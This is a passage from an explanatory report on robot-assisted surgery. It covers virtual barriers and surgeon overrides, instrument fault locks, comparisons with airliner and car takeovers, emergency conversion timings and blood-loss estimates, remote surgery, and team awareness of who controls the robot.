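Suppose barriers A and B meet at 60 degrees and the tool is in the corner, moving parallel to B and approaching A at 10 mm per second. To keep the tool from crossing A, the software adds a velocity of 10 mm per second directly away from A. Because the two barriers partly face each other, this also moves the tool towards B at 5 mm per second. The software then cancels that movement by adding 5 mm per second directly away from B, which sends the tool through A at 2.5 mm per second even though the software has corrected for both barriers.

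In the corrected design, the software multiplies the tool's whole velocity by a number between 0 and 1, so it can slow or stop the tool but can't change its direction. If the tool is 0.5 mm from a barrier and would travel 2 mm towards it before the next decision, the number is 0.5/2 = 0.25, and the tool reaches the barrier without crossing it. When several barriers are close, the software uses the smallest number that any of them requires, so a correction for one can't undo a correction for another. The disadvantage is that when the surgeon moves diagonally towards a barrier, the sideways part of the movement slows down too.

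The finished proof has 156,024 steps and covers any number of flat barriers at any angle. Checking the three-dimensional version took 70 minutes on a laptop.

The proof has limits that matter in an operation. It assumes that the tool starts on the safe side and that the robot moves as the model predicts, and it simplifies how the real robot converts force into speed. It covers the tip of the tool but not the shaft, which could press on something outside the barrier. Above all, "safe" means only that the tip is on the safe side of the planes, even if a plane is 2 mm out of place. In the bleeding example, the same guarantee prevents the surgeon from reaching the vessel.

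Engineers have since developed similar guarantees for robots that move by themselves. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) applies one to a robot that cuts early cancers from the lining of the gut. The simulated sewing robot of Empleo and colleagues, which hands over control in unfamiliar situations, also has an egg-shaped safe region. This takes effect when a stitch begins and stops the robot from wrenching the needle and tearing the tissue. Both systems use a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the robot can approach the edge of the safe region. For example, the limit might be 10 mm per second at a distance of 5 mm, 2 mm per second at 1 mm and zero at the edge. The guarantee holds only if the robot's motors keep to the permitted speed.

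A barrier that restrains the robot doesn't have to restrain the surgeon. The software could lift the barrier when the surgeon takes over, which would stop it from obstructing the surgeon but also remove its protection just when the surgeon is in a hurry.

### Barriers that follow moving tissue

Several teams have tried to keep the barrier in the right place as the tissue moves. In *Dynamic Virtual Fixture Generation Based on Intra-Operative 3D Image Feedback*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a depth camera to continuously measure the surface of the patient's chest. Each point on the surface repels the tool, most strongly at close range, so the barrier changes shape with the body. Additional forces guide the tool towards the right place to make an opening for instruments. On a model chest, the combination halved the placement error and cut the time by 35%. However, while the camera can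 image skin, it could not image an artery behind other tissue.

In the doctoral thesis *Forbidden region dynamic active constraints for tele-operative surgery* (December 2024), Cui added a moving barrier to the research version of the da Vinci. The instrument kept the required distance in every bench trial. A pilot study with human operators also found that the barrier helped them keep their distance from a moving region.

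Connolly, Ungi and colleagues (2025), in *Touching the tumor boundary*, tested a barrier that could help in breast surgery, where surgeons often cut into a tumour by mistake because they can't see or feel its edge. An operator sticks a needle with a position sensor into the tumour, then traces its outline on about 15 ultrasound images. Software joins the outlines into a solid shape. The needle moves with the tumour, and the barrier follows the needle. The surgeon holds a cutting tool attached to a small robot arm, which pushes back when the tip gets within 4 mm of the shape.

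The 4 mm distance combines a clinical standard of 2 mm of healthy tissue with an allowance for the tracker's error of about 1 or 2 mm. The needle shows the tumour's position but not changes in its shape. Connolly and colleagues assumed these would be small because tumours are stiffer than the fat around them.

Six people, including two medical trainees and a radiologist, removed tumours from gel models of breasts with and without the barrier. In the final round, two of them left much less tumour behind with the barrier, and two others left similar amounts either way. Most felt more confident with the barrier, and on average they found the work less mentally demanding but more physically demanding. They also took longer with it, at 13.9 minutes compared with 9.8, mainly because they used it to feel their way around the tumour before cutting. A barrier therefore gives information as well as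 restricting movement, and a surgeon may want to keep the information even when the restriction is a hindrance.

A surgeon can also draw a barrier during the operation. In the 2024 bone-surgery paper, the surgeon traces the region with a scalpel while an ordinary colour camera tracks the blade, without a scan or special markers. The software located the scalpel correctly only 54.7% of the time, which is far too unreliable for patients. The robot was better at enforcing the barriers, and it prevented every attempt to enter a forbidden region. When operators tried to leave a safe region, they strayed an average of 2.7 mm for about three quarters of a second.

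All of these results come from models and bench tests. They suggest that errors of 1 to 3 mm are still normal under good conditions, about the size of the error that mattered so much in the bleeding example. Better tracking would make the protection more reliable, but even a perfectly placed barrier would block the surgeon from reaching the vessel.

### Sensors and faults that lock the instruments

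A da Vinci console has a sensor that detects whether the surgeon's head is at the viewer. By default, the clinical system doesn't allow teleoperation when the surgeon isn't looking at the video, according to the *Introduction* in the documentation for dVRK, the research version of the robot. This keeps the instruments still if somebody bumps the hand controls. But it also means a surgeon can't move an instrument while looking up at the patient, and a sensor that failed to detect the surgeon's head would have the same effect. There is little public evidence on how often this has delayed an urgent action.

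Fault locks are better documented. The da Vinci Xi has main and secondary position sensors in its arms, and it stops an arm if their readings don't match. Intuitive Surgical notified customers that some of the secondary sensors were failing early, which could stop an arm during use. The fault was recoverable and left the system in a safe state. But the secondary sensors are only there to check the main ones, so an arm could stop even though its main sensor was working properly.

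A locked instrument may be holding tissue. Intuitive Surgical's draft manual for the older da Vinci Si (2014) warns that when someone presses the emergency stop, the instruments stay where they are and closed jaws remain closed, although their grip may weaken. Keeping the jaws closed is usually right, since opening them could release a clamped vessel. Pressing "Recover" on a touchscreen ends the stop.

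After a more serious fault, the team must remove every instrument from the robot and then restart it. If an instrument is gripping tissue and the console can't open it, someone beside the patient has to open the jaws by hand with a release tool. If the robot has no fault, they must press the emergency stop first, because otherwise the instrument may move or the release mechanism may break. Turning the tool too far or in the wrong direction can also move the instrument. If removing an instrument isn't medically possible, then according to the manual, the team should watch the arm closely for movement during the restart. The surgeon has no picture at the console during the restart.

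Other instruments need different procedures. Intuitive Surgical's *da Vinci Xi EndoWrist Stapler* describes a release kit for a stapler whose jaws won't open. Using the kit involves turning a tool in up to three holes on the instrument. In May 2014, Intuitive began a recall that updated its manuals and release kits and withdrew an emergency wrench for opening jaws. RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-1964-2014* (2014), which reproduces the official notice, gives no reason for withdrawing the wrench.

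A team in Japan had to use such a kit during an operation to remove a 54-year-old woman's uterus. As Kizaki, Samejima and colleagues (2026) report in *Robot-Assisted Surgery Requiring an Intraoperative Transition to Laparoscopic Surgery*, the uterus was already out and the surgeon was checking for bleeding when the da Vinci X shut down with an instrument gripping a ligament. Calls to the manufacturer and several restarts didn't get the system working again. The team pressed the emergency stop, opened the jaws with the release kit, checked that no instrument was still holding tissue and took the instruments out. It took 26 minutes from the shutdown to switch to ordinary keyhole instruments, which the team used to finish the operation. The patient's vital signs didn't change during the wait, but Kizaki and colleagues point out that bleeding would have required a faster response. An engineer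 later traced the fault to a communication error inside the console.

This was the only unrecoverable system error in 678 robotic operations at the hospital, a rate of about 0.15%. The team recorded 53 malfunctions, most of them worn or damaged instruments noticed afterwards. The case shows that a locked instrument can hold on to tissue during an operation and that the surgeon at the console may be unable to do anything about it, but one hospital's records can't establish how often a lock harms a patient.

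### Five kinds of override

An override lets the surgeon set a barrier aside. The table applies five designs to the bleeding vessel.

| Override | How the surgeon reaches the vessel | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Someone has to redraw or remove the barrier first | A necessary action is impossible when it is urgent |
| Push through | Pushes with 0.8 N or 8 N, depending on the stiffness | A slip or a hard push can also get through |
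| Held pedal | Holds down a pedal, which lifts the barrier until release | The surgeon presses the wrong pedal or presses it from habit |
| Second person's confirmation | Asks a colleague, who presses a button | The colleague is busy or can't judge the request |
| Automatic relaxation | Does nothing, because software weakens the barrier | The software misses the bleed or weakens the barrier needlessly |

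No published trial seems to have compared these designs in surgery, so the choice between them is based on general reasoning and on experiments done for other purposes.

Abbott and colleagues think surgeons may sometimes need to go past a barrier, and that designers should leave users enough control to make up for a badly placed one. But they doubt whether a barrier that gives way can still be called a barrier. The 2024 bone-surgery paper notes that engineers can tune the force so that a surgeon can consciously overcome it. Sometimes a surgeon can overcome the barrier simply because the motors are weak. The robot arm in *Touching the tumor boundary* can push with at most 3.3 N, so anyone who pushes harder gets through, however stiff the barrier is in software. *Haptic-Based Manipulation Scheme of Magnetic Nanoparticles in a Multi-Branch Blood Vessel* presents the same limit on the same type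 of device as an advantage, because it leaves the final decision to the user.

Even a barrier that the surgeon can push through may make the work harder. In an experiment that Abbott and colleagues describe, people used the Steady Hand robot to follow a curve while software guided them along it. The guidance made them more accurate. But when they had to leave the curve to reach a target, they had to push against the guidance, and stronger guidance made them significantly slower and slightly less accurate. The experiment didn't test forbidden regions, but a surgeon pushing against a barrier would probably have similar trouble placing a clamp.

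A held pedal lets the surgeon work without fighting a force, and the barrier returns when the surgeon releases it. Early users of the research da Vinci had no head sensor, so they had to keep a similar pedal pressed for the robot to move at all. dVRK's *Head sensor* calls this "quite inconvenient", and the developers came up with alternatives. This is only a mild objection to using a held pedal for the barrier, because holding a pedal for a whole operation is much more tiring than holding it while clamping a vessel. A more practical problem is that surgeons already use pedals for the clutch and the cutting current.

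Asking a second person to confirm a decision guards against a mistake by one tired or panicked surgeon. It suits decisions that can wait, such as removing bone outside the plan. During a bleed, the assistant may be busy with suction and usually sees the same bloody picture as the surgeon, so confirmation would take time and add little.

Automatic relaxation requires no action from the surgeon. *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026) comes close to this with guidance whose stiffness varies with the software's uncertainty about the path. The guidance improved accuracy in a pilot study with ten people. This approach is harder to justify for a barrier around a nerve. When tissue has shifted and the map is uncertain, a weaker barrier makes the vessel easier to reach, but the surgeon also knows less about where the nerve is, so one could equally argue for a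 larger barrier.

An override that suddenly lifts a barrier can make the instrument jump. If the software has held the instrument at the barrier while the surgeon's hand moved on, creating a pose mismatch of 10 mm, removing the barrier would send the instrument towards the hand's position, past both the vessel and the nerve. The software should keep the offset, as in an urgent takeover, so that the instrument moves only when the hand does.

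Restoring the barrier also needs care. Kouskoulas and colleagues note that their software could safely remove a barrier at any time but add one only while the tool was on the barrier's safe side. If the stiff barrier returned while the clamp was on the vessel, it would pull on the vessel with a force of 8 N. The barrier should therefore resist only further inward movement until the surgeon withdraws the instrument.

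### Hard and soft limits in airliners

For decades, aircraft designers have faced a similar choice about whether pilots can override a safety limit. Computers on modern airliners help keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. Airbus uses mostly hard limits. In normal operation, a pilot can't bank an Airbus beyond 67 degrees, however far they push the sidestick. Boeing prefers soft limits. On the 777, the control wheel becomes harder to turn when the bank passes 35 degrees, but a pilot who turns it hard enough can bank further.

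A hard limit can help a pilot act quickly. To avoid a mountain, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back and rely on the computers to prevent a stall, while a pilot with a soft limit has to judge how hard to pull.

The danger is that the computers may misjudge the limit. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The flight computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall, pushing the nose down sharply. The captain pulled back on the sidestick and reported that at first it seemed to have no effect. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 people seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the computers' method of filtering out false readings failed when two spikes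 came 1.2 seconds apart. This was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours for this family of aircraft.

A soft limit might have let the captain resist the movement sooner. But one such event in 28 million hours suggests that a hard limit can be a good choice when the machine's information is nearly always right. This is closer to being true for barriers around bone than for barriers around soft tissue, where a 2 mm error is ordinary and the anatomy changes during the operation. It therefore seems reasonable to make barriers around bone hard to cross and to give the surgeon a quick override in soft tissue.

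### The case against easy overrides

The main objection to a quick override is that surgeons would get used to it. Suppose a barrier stops the surgeon 20 times in an operation, and the first 19 times it is in the wrong place. The surgeon soon learns to press the override pedal without thinking, and does the same the twentieth time, when the barrier is correctly placed, so the instrument goes into the nerve.

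Most of this danger comes from the 19 misplaced stops. Without an override, a surgeon who met that many would have good reason to switch the barrier off before operating, and would then have no protection. If the software records every override, as McDonough and colleagues' instrument module records requests for cutting current, the hospital can see which barriers surgeons keep crossing and redraw or remove them.

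A surgeon may also press the override pedal by accident, either by mistaking it for the clutch while hurrying to stop a bleed or by resting a foot on it without noticing. To reduce this risk, the pedal could work only when the instrument is already pressing against a barrier, and lift only that barrier. The robot could also limit the instrument's speed while the pedal is down. At 5 mm per second, an accidental press of half a second would take the instrument 2.5 mm past the barrier, short of both the vessel and the nerve. A surgeon who pressed the pedal deliberately would still reach the vessel in 0.8 seconds. The team could also require a separate action to switch on the cutting current beyond the barrier, since clamping a vessel doesn't need it.

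A harder objection is that the surgeon may be wrong. A surgeon can easily misjudge where a vessel is in a pool of blood, and the barrier may be the only reminder that a nerve lies 1 mm behind the vessel. The override could keep that reminder by replacing the stiff force with a light one. At 0.2 N/mm, the surgeon would feel a gentle push of 0.8 N at the vessel, and the screen could still show the nerve's mapped position. Neither would stop a surgeon who was mistaken but determined to continue. The barrier also cannot distinguish that mistake from the movement that stops the bleeding, because in this example the two differ by only 1 mm.

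## Whether the surgeon can take over in time

An override or a smooth transfer of control helps the patient only if the surgeon uses it soon enough. The time budget runs from the first sign of trouble until it is too late to prevent harm. It may be several minutes for a slow bleed, but only a second or two for a blade that turns towards a tumour.

### Five stages of a takeover

In the opening example, blood hides the needle while the robot is sewing bowel. To take over, the surgeon has to notice the blood, understand where it comes from, decide to intervene, take back the controls and act. The times below are invented, but their total of 20 seconds is plausible.

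| Stage | What the surgeon does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees blood collecting around the needle | 5 s |
| Understand | Works out that it comes from a vessel behind the bowel | 4 s |
| Decide | Chooses to clamp the vessel now instead of letting the robot finish the stitch | 2 s |
| Regain the controls | Stops the robot and connects the hand control to the instrument | 2 s |
| Act | Steers to the vessel and closes the clamp | 7 s |

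Better engineering can shorten the fourth stage, but it saves at most two seconds out of 20. Ferraguti and colleagues' gradual alignment took about two seconds, and a constant offset takes almost no time. A surgeon who has been looking elsewhere could easily lose 15 seconds before noticing the blood.

Supervising without acting tends to lengthen the first three stages. When something goes wrong, surgeons who have been sewing by hand already know which tissue they have just pulled and what they mean to do next, while surgeons who have only watched must work this out from the screen. Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness and usually divide it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and predicting what will happen next. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) notes that people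 are bad at long periods of passive monitoring and tend to trust the automation too much. The best evidence from a surgical robot comes from Papenmeier and colleagues' study, in which students noticed failures sooner when they held the moving hand control.

Skill fades more slowly than attention. Suppose a surgeon used to place 1,000 stitches a month and a robot now places 95% of them. The surgeon still places 50, but many of those will be the difficult ones the robot couldn't manage. With so little routine practice, the surgeon may act more slowly and may hesitate to take over for fear of doing worse than the robot.

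Evidence on how fast surgical teams lose skills comes mostly from emergency drills, and it is fairly encouraging. Cubillos, Rappold and colleagues (2021), in *Design and Implementation of an Emergency Undocking Curriculum for Robotic Surgery*, found that five teams kept nearly all of their new knowledge and confidence after six months. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026), teams were faster in an unannounced drill three to five months after training than on the day of the training. However, these teams kept operating in the meantime, so the drills can't show how well a surgeon who has mostly stopped suturing can still do it.

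### What car takeovers show

Researchers have studied takeovers far more in cars than in surgery. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles, mainly on cars that drive themselves under some conditions and ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. Putting a hand on the wheel doesn't count, because drivers do that almost by reflex and about equally fast in easy and difficult situations.

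This definition excludes the time the car takes to detect the problem and the time the driver needs to finish solving it. Average takeover times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers usually took longer if they were busy with something else, especially something mentally demanding, and were faster when the danger was urgent. Long periods of passive monitoring can cause fatigue, which can also slow drivers. Findings were mixed on whether older drivers are slower. In most studies, a minority of drivers took much longer than average, so a car that allows only enough time for the average driver leaves these people too little.

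Liang and colleagues use "time budget" to mean the time between a car's request that the driver take over and the point where the car can no longer cope. Researchers often test seven seconds, but some found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation with that budget. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that recommended them, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, which left them another 6 seconds. Beyond a certain point, extra time brings little benefit, and drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

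A fast takeover can still be a poor one. Drivers who have little time to take over respond quickly but are more likely to overreact, such as by braking or swerving too hard.

Levendovics and colleagues tested this using a driving simulator controlled from a da Vinci surgical console, with a steering wheel attached to the hand controls. Fifteen drivers kept their heads out of the viewer and typed a text message while the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds. An alarm then sounded three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian, who either stepped into the road or stayed on the pavement.

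The drivers took an average of 2.8 seconds to take over in the runs that ended in a collision and 2.7 seconds in the others, so takeover speed made no clear difference. In most of the collisions they hit the kerb, which suggests they swerved before they understood what was happening. Drivers who could answer more questions about the scene afterwards had fewer collisions in the last two of the four scenarios, but the link was not statistically significant over all four. With practice they became more aware of the scene and crashed less, but they didn't take over any faster. How long or how often they had driven before made no measurable difference, so a surgeon who keeps up manual skills may still need to practise takeovers separately.

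### Which findings apply to a surgeon

Surgeons, like drivers, can almost certainly have the controls before they understand the situation. A surgeon could grab the hand controls in two seconds and still clamp the wrong vessel. Takeover times probably vary widely among surgeons too, although surgeons are a smaller and more uniformly trained group than drivers. A hospital should therefore plan for its slower takeovers rather than its average one. Surgeons will probably also need more time after they regain the controls than they need to regain them, as drivers did.

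Drivers' takeover times don't apply to surgeons. A driver can often avoid a crash by pressing one pedal, while a surgeon may have to suction blood, find a vessel and clamp it. But a surgeon supervising a robot should already be watching the operation, while many of the drivers in these studies were reading or watching videos when asked to take over. Levendovics and colleagues' texting drivers resemble a surgeon who has looked up to talk to the anaesthetist.

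Stopping is also a less reliable fallback for a surgical robot than for a car, which is usually safer once stopped, though not in every place. Stopping the robot ends its own mistake, but an open vessel keeps bleeding.

### From the console to open surgery

Sometimes taking back control isn't enough, because the robot has failed or its instruments can't stop the bleeding. The team then has to convert to open surgery. They undock the robot by removing its instruments, detaching its arms from the patient and moving it away. Meanwhile, the surgeon leaves the console, puts on a sterile gown and gloves, and comes to the table. The American College of Surgeons lists major bleeding, complex anatomy and loss of the view as common reasons for an emergency conversion.

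Emergency conversions are rare, so most of the published timings come from simulations. Bludevich and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent robotic surgery conversions*, cite figures that imply a rate of about 1% in robotic operations to remove a lobe of the lung.

In *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (Ballas, Cesta and colleagues, 2019), 21 gynaecologists operated on a model in which a large vessel began to bleed. Before training, they took an average of 139 seconds from recognising the emergency to opening the abdomen. Four weeks later, after a practical lesson and some reading, they took 89 seconds. Staff playing the rest of the team did only what the surgeon told them, so the exercise tested how well the surgeon gave orders and how fast everyone moved.

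In *Development of a Surgical Safety Training Program and Checklist for Conversion* (Zattoni, Morlacco and colleagues, 2017), teams took 86.5 seconds to convert from robotic kidney surgery if they had four hours of teaching beforehand, and 116.5 seconds if they were taught afterwards. The difference may be due to chance. Hübler and colleagues simulated a cardiac arrest rather than a bleed, and measured the time until someone began chest compressions. They also cite two similar earlier exercises, by Patki and colleagues and by Huser and colleagues. *When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that cut its undocking time from three minutes to 40 seconds through repeated drills.

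| Simulation | What the team timed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballas and colleagues | Recognising a bleed to opening the abdomen | 139 s | 89 s |
| Hübler and colleagues | Cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 58 s | 32 s |
| Patki and colleagues | Cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 101 s | 48 s |
| Huser and colleagues | Cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 71 s | 25 s |
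| Hospital described by Büdeyri and colleagues | Undocking | 180 s | 40 s |

Hübler and colleagues measured undocking at about 30 seconds in the first drill and 33 in the last, so the teams didn't get any faster at it. They saved time by starting to undock after 7 seconds instead of 19, and by beginning compressions sooner once the robot was out of the way. Training had mostly shortened the time spent noticing, deciding and coordinating.

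Teams took an average of 21 seconds to undock a da Vinci and 41 to undock a Hugo, a Medtronic robot with each arm on its own cart. They still began chest compressions about equally soon with both, partly because in five of the nine Hugo drills someone started compressions before the last arms were undocked.

Bludevich and colleagues studied six full operating-room teams using a model with a pig's heart and lungs. The surgeon deliberately cut the artery to the lung, causing heavy bleeding. After deciding to convert to open surgery, the surgeon took 90 to 193 seconds to reach the table, with an average of 132. Undocking the robot took 71 seconds on average. The four trained teams completed 99% of the critical steps on a checklist, compared with 90% for the two untrained teams. The trained teams also undocked faster, but their surgeons did not reach the table sooner. With so few teams, none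 of the differences in time was statistically significant.

In one of the untrained teams, the surgeon reached the table in 90 seconds, faster than any other surgeon, and the team removed its instruments in 89 seconds, far faster than any other team. But it was by far the slowest to undock, at 214 seconds, and it missed the most critical steps. Its members didn't discuss how to undock, got in each other's way and failed to keep pressure on the artery while they removed the instruments, so in a patient the artery could have bled freely.

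In *The value of open conversion simulations during robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Zattoni, Guttilla and colleagues reduced the time taken to convert to open surgery by 55.2% over a series of simulations, and the last conversions were free of errors. According to *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, a review that discusses this experiment, slower conversions had more errors, and most errors came from doing steps in the wrong order.

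Real conversions may take longer than these drills suggest. At Hübler and colleagues' hospital, undocking after ordinary operations took 4 minutes for the da Vinci and 5.6 minutes for the Hugo. Nobody was in a hurry, but a real patient is also harder to disconnect than a mannequin. Sakakura, Nakada and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency rollout and conversion procedures during the three-arm robotic open-thoracotomy-view approach*, say their team can remove the robot in 20 seconds or less while a second assistant concentrates on stopping the bleeding. The team rehearses often, but none of its 88 patients needed an emergency opening of the chest. By contrast, the switch to keyhole instruments after the da Vinci shutdown in Japan took 26 minutes.

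### How much blood a delay costs

Suppose a vessel bleeds at a constant 200 mL per minute. The blood lost is

blood lost = bleeding rate × time until someone controls the bleeding

At a bleeding rate of 200 mL per minute, a patient loses 67 mL of blood during a 20-second takeover at the console and 600 mL during a three-minute conversion. The following figures use published times and the same rate.

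| Event | Time | Blood lost at 200 mL/min |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover at the console (illustrative) | 20 s | 67 mL |
| Opening the abdomen after training (Ballas and colleagues) | 89 s | 297 mL |
| Surgeon reaching the table, average (Bludevich and colleagues) | 132 s | 440 mL |
| Opening the abdomen before training (Ballas and colleagues) | 139 s | 463 mL |
| Surgeon reaching the table, slowest (Bludevich and colleagues) | 193 s | 643 mL |
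| Switching to keyhole instruments after the shutdown in Japan | 26 min | 5,200 mL |

An adult has roughly 5 litres of blood, so an uncontrolled bleed at this rate would have been fatal during the 26-minute switch. The patient wasn't bleeding, though, and in an emergency the team would have opened the abdomen instead of setting up keyhole instruments.

The other figures are minimums, because the patient is still bleeding when the abdomen is open and the surgeon has reached the table. The surgeon then has to find the vessel. The surgeon may also spend time at the console trying to stop the bleeding before converting. Adding a failed 20-second attempt to a 139-second conversion brings the blood loss to 530 mL.

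The same formula gives a time limit. To keep the loss below 1 litre, the team has 1,000/200 = 5 minutes, which is enough for every simulated conversion in the table. But large vessels can bleed much faster. In Cubillos and colleagues' simulations, a major vessel bled and the robot broke down at the same moment. Training shortened undocking by 40 seconds and reduced blood loss by 500 mL. If the faster undocking accounted for the whole reduction, the simulated vessel was bleeding at 750 mL per minute, though the true rate may have been lower because the teams also made fewer mistakes. At 750 mL per minute, the team would have only 80 seconds before the loss reached a litre, and even Ballas and colleagues' trained surgeons took longer than that.

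A few spoonfuls of blood can also cover the camera's view, hiding the vessel long before the blood loss becomes dangerous. The surgeon may therefore have much less time to clamp the vessel from the console than to save the patient's life.

### When the surgeon is far away

In remote surgery, the surgeon operates over a network and may be hundreds of miles from the patient. Kelly (2026) reports in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* that companies are preparing for remote surgery to become more widely available.

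Distance itself adds little delay. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip between places 1,000 km apart takes about 10 milliseconds. Network equipment and video processing add more. If these delays total 200 milliseconds, on top of the 230-millisecond lag that Kim and colleagues measured in their console, an instrument moving at 20 mm per second would be 8.6 mm behind the surgeon's commands, compared with 4.6 mm without the network.

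A patient bleeding at 200 mL per minute loses less than 1 mL in 200 milliseconds, but the surgeon has to move more slowly to stay accurate. The surgeon would have to stay below about 4.7 mm per second to keep the instrument within 2 mm of its commanded position. At that speed, moving 5 cm to a vessel would take nearly 11 seconds instead of 2.5, and the patient would lose about 27 mL more blood.

Losing the connection is worse, because the surgeon can no longer control the robot. The robot has to detect that commands have stopped arriving, hold the instruments still and alert the people beside the patient. At the rate above, the patient loses 33 mL of blood during a 10-second interruption. If the connection doesn't come back, someone in the room has to take over. That person must be able to open the abdomen and control the bleeding, not just restart the robot, because the remote surgeon can't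 walk over from the console in two minutes.

The recommendations in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) partly support giving the bedside team this role. Fifty-two people who work in robotic operating rooms, mostly surgeons and their assistants, voted on what a team should do in an emergency. All 42 who voted on the question agreed that a suitably trained bedside assistant may open the abdomen and pack it to slow the bleeding before the console surgeon has put on a gown. But 41 of 42 agreed that the bedside team shouldn't start removing instruments without an explicit instruction from the console surgeon.

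That second rule makes sense when everyone is in one room, but in remote surgery a lost connection could leave the team waiting for an instruction that can't arrive. The remote and local surgeons should therefore agree beforehand how long an interruption may last before the local surgeon takes charge. A patient bleeding at 200 mL per minute would lose 100 mL in thirty seconds, so the limit should be shorter if the patient is already bleeding. The local surgeon also needs to have followed the operation closely, or they will start with the same loss of awareness as in any other takeover.

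Task autonomy could make remote surgery less sensitive to delay. A robot that sews using its own cameras and a computer in the operating room doesn't have to wait for the network at each movement. But the remote surgeon would supervise it through a delayed picture, so they would notice trouble later.

### Whether partial autonomy asks too much

Critics of partial autonomy argue that it demands more of surgeons than either manual surgery or full autonomy. They say the robot does the easy parts and returns control at the worst moment, to a surgeon who has been paying less attention and has had less practice. In their view, a surgeon who operates by hand throughout is always ready to act, and a fully autonomous robot wouldn't need a surgeon to take over.

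The argument is strongest when the harm comes quickly. Suppose the blade of Kilmer and colleagues' kidney robot, cutting at 2 mm per second, turned straight towards a tumour 6 mm away. If a monitor like Huang and colleagues' raised an alarm 0.98 seconds later, and the surgeon then took 2.7 seconds to respond, like the drivers at the da Vinci console, the blade would have travelled 7.4 mm, ending 1.4 mm inside the tumour. These figures come from unrelated experiments, but they illustrate that a supervisor can do little about a mistake that causes harm within three seconds.

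The usual reply is that a robot can give the surgeon more time by stopping itself. If the kidney robot stopped at the alarm, the blade would travel only about 2 mm, leaving 4 mm of healthy tissue. The surgeon could then take a minute to work out what went wrong. Stopping works well for the robot's own errors, provided the monitor detects them. Where the monitor might miss an error, the surgeon can approve each cut in advance, as Kilmer and colleagues required.

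For a bleed, the robot would have to press on the vessel, as surgeons already do with its instruments. *Intraoperative Catastrophes during Robotic Lung Resection* describes seven severe bleeds, six from the artery to the lung or its branches and one from the aorta. Each time, the surgeon immediately compressed the injury to gain time to plan. Five patients needed an emergency conversion to open surgery, for which the article recommends keeping one robotic instrument pressed on the bleeding point until the chest is open and continuing to watch through the camera. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' *Emergency Conversion Simulation* teaches surgeons to keep up the pressure while the bedside assistant begins opening the chest. In Ryan and colleagues' survey, all 40 people who voted on the question agreed that the arm controlling a bleed must stay until the team has another way to control it.

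If pressure reduces the bleeding from 200 to 20 mL per minute after 10 seconds, the patient loses 90 mL during a three-minute conversion, 33 mL in the first 10 seconds and 57 mL afterwards. Without pressure, the patient would lose 600 mL. The saving of 510 mL is about three times what Ballas and colleagues' training would save at 200 mL per minute by making the conversion 50 seconds faster.

In those lung operations, however, the surgeon found the vessel and pressed on it. A robot acting alone would have to recognise the source of the bleeding through the blood, and blood made STAR's software fail in 2018. It would be easier to have the surgeon place the instrument and then let the robot maintain the pressure while the surgeon leaves the console. Current robots can hold an instrument still, but the robot would also have to adjust the force as the tissue moved, because too little would let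 the bleeding restart and too much could tear the vessel.

The surgeon and assistant would also have to open the patient with the robot still in the way, because Ryan and colleagues' panel recommended keeping it beside the patient until the team has removed the arm that controls the bleeding.

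## Making clear who is in control, compared with autopilot

Suppose the surgeon in the opening example stops the robot and takes over one instrument to clamp the vessel. The bedside assistant doesn't hear about the takeover, thinks the robot has paused for a fresh needle, and reaches in to change the tool. The takeover itself worked, but the assistant has mode confusion, a mistaken belief about what a machine is doing or who controls it.

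### What each person needs to know

When control passes between surgeon and robot, the team needs to know who now moves each instrument, what the robot will do next, what it won't do, and who may stop it. What the robot won't do is the easiest to overlook. The kidney robot, for example, had no routine for controlling bleeding, so an assistant who assumed it did might lose time waiting for it to act.

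The surgeon and the software may also control different parts of the robot at the same time. The surgeon might take over the arm nearest the vessel while the robot keeps holding the bowel with another. If a robot has three instruments and a camera, and either the surgeon or the software can control each of them, there are 16 possible arrangements.

| Person | What they most need to know | What could go wrong otherwise |
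|---|---|---|
| Console surgeon | Which instruments follow the hand controls, and what the robot will do with the others | The surgeon pulls on tissue that the robot is still holding |
| Bedside assistant | Which arms may move, and which instruments must stay in place | An arm hits the assistant's hand, or the assistant removes an instrument that is clamping a vessel |
| Anaesthetist | Whether there is a bleed, and whether the robot is still attached to the patient | Blood arrives late, or someone moves the table with instruments inside the patient |
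| Scrub nurse, who prepares the instruments | Which tool comes next, and who will use it | The nurse prepares a needle when the surgeon needs a clip |
| Circulating nurse, who fetches supplies | Whether the team may convert to open surgery | The instruments for open surgery aren't ready |

### Why the team may not notice a change

The surgeon's console typically stands 2 to 5 metres from the patient, according to the review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*. At a closed console, the surgeon's head is inside the viewer, so the surgeon can't see the team. The people at the bedside may not see each other well either, because the robot stands between them, according to *Communication and Contextual Factors in Robotic-Assisted Surgical Teams*.

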